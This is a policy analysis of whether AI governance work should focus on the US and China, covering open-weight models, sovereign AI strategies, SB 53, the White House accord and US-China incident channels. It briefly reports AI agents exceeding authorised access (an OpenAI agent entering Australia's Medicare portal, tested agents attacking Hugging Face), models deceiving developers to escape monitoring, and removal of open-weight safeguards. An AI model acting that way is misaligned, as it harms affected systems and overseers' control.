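Because open-weight models are only about half a year behind, a rule on American developers can achieve only a limited amount by itself. Suppose Congress required every American model to refuse help with a certain kind of cyberattack. Some months later, criminals could get the same help from an open-weight model by removing its safeguards. The delay would still be valuable if defenders used it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, although checking and fixing them takes longer. Once the delay was over, protection would depend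 on whether hospitals and power companies had installed the fixes, and their own governments can do more about that than Congress can.

There is a good argument that rules on American developers would have a longer effect. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, their Chinese rivals would have older models to learn from and might slow down by a similar amount.

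If that is right, the United States could require longer safety testing without an agreement with Beijing and still keep most of its lead. This makes a US-only focus more defensible than it would be if China progressed independently. The estimate is uncertain, though, and Chinese companies might respond by doing more original research. ChinaTalk judges that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead more than delaying releases would.

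Open-weight models also make the rest of the world more dependent on Chinese decisions. Beijing could forbid its companies to publish their best models, or the companies could stop for commercial reasons. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and giving models away doesn't help them earn more. A ministry that relied on these models would keep the ones it had already downloaded, so it would fall behind gradually rather than lose access overnight, as Fable's users did.

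### Four scenarios for the rest of the world

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment combine the speed of AI progress with the frontier premium to produce four scenarios. The two variables are related, because a constant lag can mean a growing premium if progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled once a year, a model six and a half months behind the leader could manage tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. If it doubled every four months, the same model could manage tasks only about a third as long.

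| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

A two-country focus misses the least in Chokepoint World, where one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, the gap between American and Chinese models grows rapidly, and Washington has the motive and the means to restrict access. Even a US-only focus would capture most decisions about who gets the best models. The main exceptions would be the supplier countries, since Winter-Levy considers chokepoints most valuable where AI most threatens other countries' economic and political standing. A Dutch embargo would act slowly and might come too late if progress is fast, so Taiwanese fabrication and South Korean memory would probably matter more.

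In Tiered Access, the US government could still decide who gets the best models, but slower progress would give other governments years to negotiate or build alternatives. An analyst who ignored those governments would therefore miss more than if progress were faster.

The case for focusing on the United States and China is weakest when the frontier premium is small, because cutting off access achieves little if anyone can run a model nearly as good as the best. Results then depend on how well each country uses AI and handles its misuse. In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, progress is slow and governments would have time to learn from one another. Faster progress in Transform or Die would force them to adapt quickly, so differences in their competence could matter even more. China would remain important in both scenarios as long as Chinese companies supplied most of the open-weight models.

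The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of the Chokepoint World scenario in the June restrictions, but Chinese developers were still only about half a year behind, and most of them were publishing their best models.

### Proposed ways out

*Sovereign AI* usually means a country's attempt to gain more control over the AI it uses. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) recommended four strategies before the June order tested them in practice. None would have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June, but a country's position afterwards would have depended on which strategy it had followed.

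A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain and trade its product for guaranteed access to models. The June order would have overridden any promise from Anthropic, so the guarantee would need to come from the American government. Specialising also takes foresight, because nobody knows which supplier will be as hard to replace in the 2030s as ASML is now. Chatham House wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers of such companies, and considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British lab DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain.

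Aligning with one superpower is quicker. The United Arab Emirates, for example, became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. But the June order applied to aligned countries as much as to others. Chatham House advises writing access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, into bilateral agreements. This now looks like the most important part of the strategy.

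Hedging means combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does with American chips and its own Japanese-language models. This would have helped most in June, because a ministry that could switch models would have lost little. It requires skilled staff and systems that work with more than one supplier. A country that hedges is still exposed if all its suppliers run on American chips.

The remaining strategy is to share costs and bargaining power with other countries. Brookings proposes a version in which Europe, Japan and South Korea pool resources for large-scale work, such as big training runs, and keep control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and the most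 plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

Brookings expects Washington to resist, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its military alliances to discourage members. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American AI declaration. The letter said that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

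Leicht's plan for an allied frontier developer is more ambitious and would cost about $500 billion over four years. Governments would treat the project like a warplane, which they buy for its capability and not to make a profit. The developer would operate like a private company, with high salaries for engineers and little political interference. For a coalition the size of the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea, with a combined GDP of roughly $30 trillion, the annual cost would be about 0.4 per cent of GDP, which is affordable if they treat AI as a matter of defence.

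Getting the chips could be harder than finding the money. Japan's new Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. A frontier developer would need far more. Leicht expects the United States might refuse to supply them, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, and he wants the allies to threaten to restrict their own semiconductor exports in return. Such a developer would therefore depend on the allies' willingness to restrict those exports before it had produced anything.

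The danger would fall as chips arrived, since Washington can't easily disable hardware already in a foreign data centre. Brookings suggests that governments jointly buy reserves of chips, which would help for the same reason. But spending is still far below what either plan requires. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money in total.

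## Have the two governments made rules for advanced AI, alone or together?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government can stop a model, but it covered two models from one company and set no general rule. Supporters of a two-country focus expect the American and Chinese governments to go further and set the main rules for advanced AI.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on how companies build frontier models. President Trump had relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, while a few American states had written binding rules. China had binding rules, though most covered services offered to the public rather than training. The two governments had agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

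### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is the closest thing to a federal rule for frontier developers. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

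Most of the argument about the bill concerns this last provision, an example of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. An earlier draft by the same two members would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep any stricter law. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

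The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill from January, but Trump could veto it. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Some Republicans might supply them, since members of both parties have just formed a House caucus on AI safety, but finding enough would probably be hard.

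### What the President has done

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. Under the text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might not count.

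Developers may be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. Other developers will have noticed that Anthropic, during the June cut-off, promised the government earlier access to important new models.

Outsiders can't easily judge the arrangement because the administration still hadn't published it by 9 September. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish it. The groups, which ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, worried that a process known only to the largest companies would favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers.

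In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not what safety researchers mean by it. The task force can recommend rules but can't make them, and its report is due within 120 days, in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents.

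### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
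- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and test methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

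None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. A company could keep every promise, learn that its controls had failed, and tell no one outside the company. Clayton said in October that his task force had agreed on a "protocol" to ensure that companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The accord would be much more useful if that protocol gave officials the audit reports.

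The accord could also be a first draft of a law. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies would find it harder to oppose such a law after signing the accord.

### State law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a frontier model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is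 an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 also requires these companies to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. This is unusual, because China's generative AI measures and the EU's control over its market do little about unreleased models.

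One of the law's large weaknesses is its penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The other is the definition of an incident. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California.

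New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

Other states have taken up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315 and Utah with HB 286. The Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary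 with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### Whether Washington has overridden the states

Congress has not pre-empted these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve something similar to the ban by executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

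In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group also has a good case against the President, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers and sometimes withhold federal money, but it can't repeal a state law.

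Washington has still influenced state AI laws through pressure where it hasn't succeeded through law. The Utah bill failed after a letter from Washington. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, but before any court had ruled. Washington's pressure may not have been the only cause in either case, because industry groups also oppose such laws and state legislators have doubts of their own. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

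Industry objects that companies would have to follow many conflicting state rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, expects the costs to be heaviest for small businesses. The objection is serious for laws on chatbots or hiring software, but weaker for frontier safety laws, because the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and New York has copied much of its text.

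### What this means for the two-country focus

Apart from export controls, the binding rules on how American companies develop frontier models come from California and the EU, and soon from New York. An analyst who followed only Congress and the White House would have missed California's law, SB 53. The prediction that national governments would set the main rules has so far been largely wrong for the United States.

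The geographical claim holds up better, because California is in the United States. Someone with a US-only focus can fairly answer that state governments were always part of American policy, but including them changes the work analysts do. Legislators in Sacramento and Albany have smaller staffs than Congress does. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers, from 42 states, who signed a letter in June opposing a three-year freeze on their AI laws. Many of them would probably welcome help.

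Congress has not acted yet, but it also remains important because it could undo what the states have done. A federal law that limited what states can require would replace the main duties in SB 53, while one that set only a minimum standard would keep those duties and add some in the other 48 states.

The role of companies is a bigger problem for the two-country focus. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended. A developer with a lax framework and weak controls could comply with both the law and the accord. The limits on a model therefore depend heavily on documents written by employees of a few companies, who may take ideas from a British evaluator or the EU's code of practice as readily as from the White House.

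### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of principle with no means of checking compliance.

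AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes the discussion as light. The two sides did agree to talk about safety protocols, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried.

The talks produced more definite agreements when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The lists match on the main points, but they do not both include everything that American officials have since claimed.

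| Meeting | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" established | "AI Dialogue" agreed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Calling the technology "super intelligence" | Agreed | Not among the eight outcomes |
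| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to the Treasury Secretary | Not in the Global Times report |

The September entries come from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The disagreement over the name is minor, but it shows how an American account can present as mutual something that the Chinese one leaves out. It is reasonable to treat a commitment as an agreement when both governments published it, but a commitment that only one published is that government's claim about their conversation.

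None of these is a treaty or requires either government to restrain a developer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel needs

A hotline works only if both sides know when to use it. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, contrasts the US-China AI channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both governments understood then what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has yet settled what counts as an AI incident.

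Experts who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, differed on which AI incidents the two governments would warn each other about. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect a warning whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Triolo's definition would produce many more warnings, and earlier ones.

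Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules making its companies report serious incidents. Suppose an American company's agent broke into the records of a hospital in Chengdu without hurting anyone. The White House could warn Beijing only if it knew about the break-in, and no general federal rule would oblige the company to report it. SB 53's definition of an incident might not cover it either. A channel between presidents would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any faster.

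Whether the channel works therefore depends partly on American domestic politics, including the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules and the task force's report. It also depends on whether Chinese companies have to report break-ins by their agents as well as illegal content.

Even a good channel would produce modest results. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

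### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the mood was warm but that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips. The American government had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

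The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. The state-run Global Times (2026), drawing on Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report mentions no agreement about military decisions. An analyst shouldn't count one as a commitment until the Chinese government confirms it, though Xi's phrase about human control could cover military decisions, and Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publish.

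Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would meet the second standard but not the first. The two governments would have to choose between the standards in a written agreement, and armed forces on both sides have reasons to prefer the second.

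Trump and Xi also differed over who should make rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he accepted that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). EconoTimes is a weaker source than a news agency, but the remark fits Trump's resistance to regulation at home. The article also reports that China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on AI, but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

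The two positions are compatible if Trump means cooperation between two governments and Xi wants a wider system too. In July Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. Beijing gives up little by making that call while Washington refuses to discuss global rules, so it isn't much evidence of what China would accept in a treaty.

### What other governments have built

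A few days before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Tribune, they proposed that companies publish safety protocols and undergo mandatory testing with outside review, and that governments agree on standards and report serious incidents to each other. The leaders also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems reach dangerous capabilities.

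The call has no powers of its own and has so far produced only a text. The United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign it. Britain has the most developed public testing body outside the two superpowers, and Japan and South Korea are two of the main suppliers to the chip industry. India is the country that a coalition like Conjecture and ControlAI's would most need to meet its population threshold.

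The UN has two new bodies on AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve as individuals and write reports on the evidence. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, although the United States voted against it. The panel can't tell a government or a company what to do. According to The Tribune, it concluded that the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was testing, had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

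The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member and meets yearly, but it can't regulate anything. It may still be the only forum where officials from a country such as Ghana meet American and Chinese officials to discuss AI governance.

In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. It was meant to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and bring national rules and standards closer together. The proposal did not include foreign inspections of Chinese developers. India has stayed out, which The Tribune attributes to mutual distrust. WAICO could still affect frontier development indirectly if its members adopted Chinese technical standards and American companies had to meet them to sell in those countries.

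The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya took part, but China did not. The network has since taken a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members have no joint authority over developers, but they have run tests together, which can produce results that developers can use. In one exercise, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English.

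### Two readings of the record

The EU's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, so binding rules don't always depend on Washington and Beijing. The narrower claim that international control of frontier developers depends on them fits the record well. No international body has the power to inspect or stop a frontier developer, and the leaders who want such a body could only ask the UN to consider it. On this view, an analyst should treat the other forums as places to prepare ideas until the two governments are ready.

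The other reading is that the two governments are leaving room for others to help shape the rules. They have agreed to warn each other about incidents without defining "incident", and Washington has asked companies to undergo audits without choosing a method. Someone still has to supply the definition and the method. The Tribune wants India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves and present them to everyone else. A standard from Singapore or London might spread simply because it was ready first.

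Other governments seem able to act more freely when a rule binds no one. The US federal government lost the vote on a UN panel that only writes reports, and appears to have accepted the result. It has worked much harder against rules with penalties, linking tariff relief to changes in European law and opposing a bill in Utah. This suggests that other governments can contribute definitions and test methods fairly easily but will meet strong resistance over enforcement. The evidence is mainly about the United States, since China supports international rules in general terms and few proposals have yet tested what it would accept.

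The first real use of the incident channel would help show which of the two readings is right. If US and Chinese officials adopted a definition or reporting form that other governments had written, that would be good evidence that those governments have room to influence the two countries' rules. If the United States and China wrote their own and other countries then copied it, the case for focusing on the two would look stronger.

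A harder test would come if the leaders behind the September call made incident reporting compulsory in their own countries. If developers complied even though Washington objected, that would show that a group without either superpower can bind them. Developers might instead ask the American government for help, as Leicht expects them to do in Europe. If the group then dropped the requirement, that would be strong evidence for the narrow version of the first reading.

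It would also help to know what reasons Britain, Japan and South Korea, all close American allies, gave their own officials for not signing. If they stayed out to avoid offending Washington, the United States had an effective veto over a text with no legal force. If they merely disliked the proposals, we can infer little about American power from their absence.

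## Choosing the geographic scope for a given question

In the introduction's formula, the value of one more analyst studying a government equals that government's influence divided by the number of people already studying it. The formula's usefulness depends on how quickly the returns to analysis diminish and how easily analysis sways each government.

### An example with diminishing returns

The first analyst to study a government can read its main laws and point out obvious mistakes, while the 900th may struggle to find anything new. We can model this simply by assuming that each doubling of the number of analysts adds the same value, which leads to the formula in the introduction.

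Suppose one country has 70 per cent of the influence over some outcome and 900 analysts study it. A group of other countries has 10 per cent and 30 analysts, and governments outside the comparison have the rest. The next analyst adds about 0.00078 (0.70/900) by studying the country and about 0.00333 (0.10/30), or about four times as much, by studying the group. Studying the country adds more only if the group's influence falls below about 2.3 per cent (30 × 0.00078).

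The group's advantage shrinks as analysts move to it. Once 86 had moved, 814 would study the country and 116 the group, and one more analyst would add about as much in either place. So even in this example, seven-eighths of the analysts should study the dominant country.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Country | Group | Group's value relative to the country's |
|---|---|---|---|
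| Original example | 0.70/900 | 0.10/30 | 4.3 times |
| Analysis sways the country five times as easily | 5 × 0.70/900 | 0.10/30 | 0.86 times |
| Analysis sways the group twice as easily | 0.70/900 | 2 × 0.10/30 | 8.6 times |
| Effects on people count for half | 0.375/900 | 0.25/30 | 20 times |
| Quadrupling the analysts doubles the value | 0.70/(2√900) | 0.10/(2√30) | 0.78 times |

The row on effects assumes that 5 per cent of the people affected live in the country and 40 per cent in the group. Averaging those shares with the shares of influence gives 0.375 for the country and 0.25 for the group. The group's figure is probably too high, because a government can't prevent every harm to its own people, and a good rule in the dominant country may protect people elsewhere. A fairer version would count only the effects that each government could change.

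In the last row, returns diminish more slowly, and the next analyst should study the dominant country after all. This makes it harder to use the formula to criticise a US-only focus, because nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish. The original formula also gives silly answers for very small numbers, such as sending the next analyst to a country with one analyst and 0.1 per cent of the influence rather than to the dominant country.

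Crowding also varies between questions about the same country. Hundreds of people may follow Congress while three study how the Commerce Department checks who rents American chips abroad. An analyst should therefore count the people working on a question, not everyone who works on that government.

### Where the people and money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on AI safety outside technical research, mainly in policy, governance and advocacy. The four largest organisations in its table are the European AI Office with 50 people, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) with 40, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre with 25 each. The table doesn't give locations, but all four are in Europe, and together they make up over a quarter of the total.

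That looks like evidence against American dominance, but the numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The table also leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). It lists ten staff for China's AI Safety and Development Association, which the notes describe as a network with no staff.

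An office's location is also a poor guide to which government its staff study. GovAI's main office is in London, and its researchers have worked on British and EU policy, but it held its first Washington fellowship in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out plans for more research and training focused on the United States, including a course for congressional and executive branch staff.

Other training programmes lead to Washington too. All fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy spend their first two weeks there, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. The Horizon Fellowship funds one or two years in full-time American policy jobs. Brussels also has a fellowship, so these examples don't show what share of trainees end up in Washington. They fit Leicht's complaint that many people who want to help their home countries move to US-focused work, though he gives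 no figures.

The best list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, has no geographical breakdown either. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026, including technical research and some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $400 million of the 2025 total, so its decisions alone could change where much of the field works. If spending does triple, a headcount from 2025 will soon be a poor guide to how crowded each topic is.

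The Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) *AI safety* finds that 21 per cent of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation, compared with 12 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Germany, and 4 per cent each for Britain and India. But safety research isn't the same as governance research, and some articles lack information about where the authors work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the estimates "fuzzy" and covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, so it would miss a paper published entirely in Portuguese.

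*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) identifies 510 papers on governing the kinds of AI system that the Act bans or treats as high-risk. The United States produced the most, followed by China, Britain and Australia, even though a European law defined the topics. Education was by far the largest topic, however, so the ranking is weak evidence of who studies frontier developers.

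None of these sources counts researchers by the government they study, so they don't provide real numbers for the formula. MATS, a research training programme, commissioned a map of the field's staff and spending in spring 2026. The map would help most if it recorded what people work on as well as where they are based.

Even without that count, an analyst can ask which governments could change the answer to a given question. The relevant countries differ considerably across the five questions below.

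### Stopping a dangerous training run

The analysis must include the country where the developer is based and the country where the chips are. If an American company is training a model in Texas, both are the United States, and a US-only answer covers who could order a halt and how quickly. A narrow focus works better for this question than for any of the other four. If the data centre is in the United Arab Emirates, the analyst also needs to know whether the Emirati government could cut the power, and whether it would if the US government asked.

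If the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing, the analysis has to include China as well as the United States. Stopping one American training run might delay the model by only a few months unless China stopped its equivalent run. The analysis also has to include any other country that could train the model during a long halt. The EU matters less, because it has no power to stop training in the United States.

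### Controlling chips

Which countries matter depends on where in the supply chain the control applies. Tracking new chips from the factory requires Taiwan's cooperation. Limits on chipmaking equipment require cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, and controls on fast memory require it from South Korea. A rule about rented computing power requires cooperation from countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, whose data centres serve foreign customers.

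All of these analyses should include China if it is the target. An analyst has to estimate how many chips Chinese companies can make, smuggle or rent, and what the Chinese government might withhold in return.

Someone who studied only the United States could explain the November 2026 rule on remote access in detail but couldn't say whether it works, because much of the enforcement happens abroad.

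### Liability for harm by a foreign model

If an American model recommends a wrong dose to a hospital in India and a patient dies, the family has to find a court that will hear the case, show that somebody is liable under the law that court applies, and collect damages. The analysis needs to cover India, where the harm happened, and the United States, where the developer has most of its assets. It may also need to cover a third country if a company there adapted the model before selling it to the hospital.

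An American court might decline to hear the case. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, victims sued the company in the United States. A federal court in New York sent the case to India in 1986, and Union Carbide settled there three years later for $470 million. An analyst who knew only American liability law would have missed the Indian courts, which mattered most.

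Local law can also give injured people a defendant who is easier to sue. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In a country without a rule like this, people may have to pursue a developer in California. American law still matters then, because a plaintiff who wins in India may need an American court to enforce the judgment.

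### Replacing lost tax revenue

The most important country here is the one losing the revenue. In the earlier customer service example, a US-only answer would miss nearly everything the agents' government could do about the lost income tax, such as taxing the savings of local companies or changing how it pays for unemployment benefits.

It could also try to tax the developer. A tax at 3 per cent, the rate of Canada's digital services tax, would raise only $12 million on the AI service's $400 million of local sales. The United States may object even to a tax that small. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The analysis should therefore include the United States because it might retaliate, even though it can't fix another country's tax system.

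If the agents worked for foreign companies, the analysis also has to cover the countries where those companies are based. The AI service would be sold in those countries too, so the agents' government might not collect even the $12 million.

China matters much less for this question unless Chinese companies supply the AI or employed the agents. An analyst who included China out of habit would waste time that could be spent on the tax records of the country being studied.

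### Responding to a cross-border incident

An analyst needs to follow the warning about an attack from the developer to the people who can fix the damaged system, which means studying both the developer's home country and the victim's. If the attack passed through servers in a third country, police there may have to preserve the records.

An analysis of the Medicare breach that covered only the US would end with OpenAI sending its email. It would leave out who reads the inbox, whether that person can recognise a serious incident, and who can take the system offline.

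When an incident affects many countries, governments can't easily combine reports that describe the same attack in different ways. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists among its references. An analyst would need to check which governments use it. Some institutions outside the richest countries are also working on this problem. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* reports that the launch of a research network covering Asia, Africa and Latin America ended with commitments to contribute to incident-reporting tools.

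### One researcher and a whole field

A researcher's skills can outweigh the fourfold advantage in the example. A former Senate staffer who speaks no Korean might be ten times as useful in Washington as in Seoul, and should probably stay in Washington even if far too few people in the field study South Korea. A funder has more freedom because it can look to hire somebody who reads Korean.

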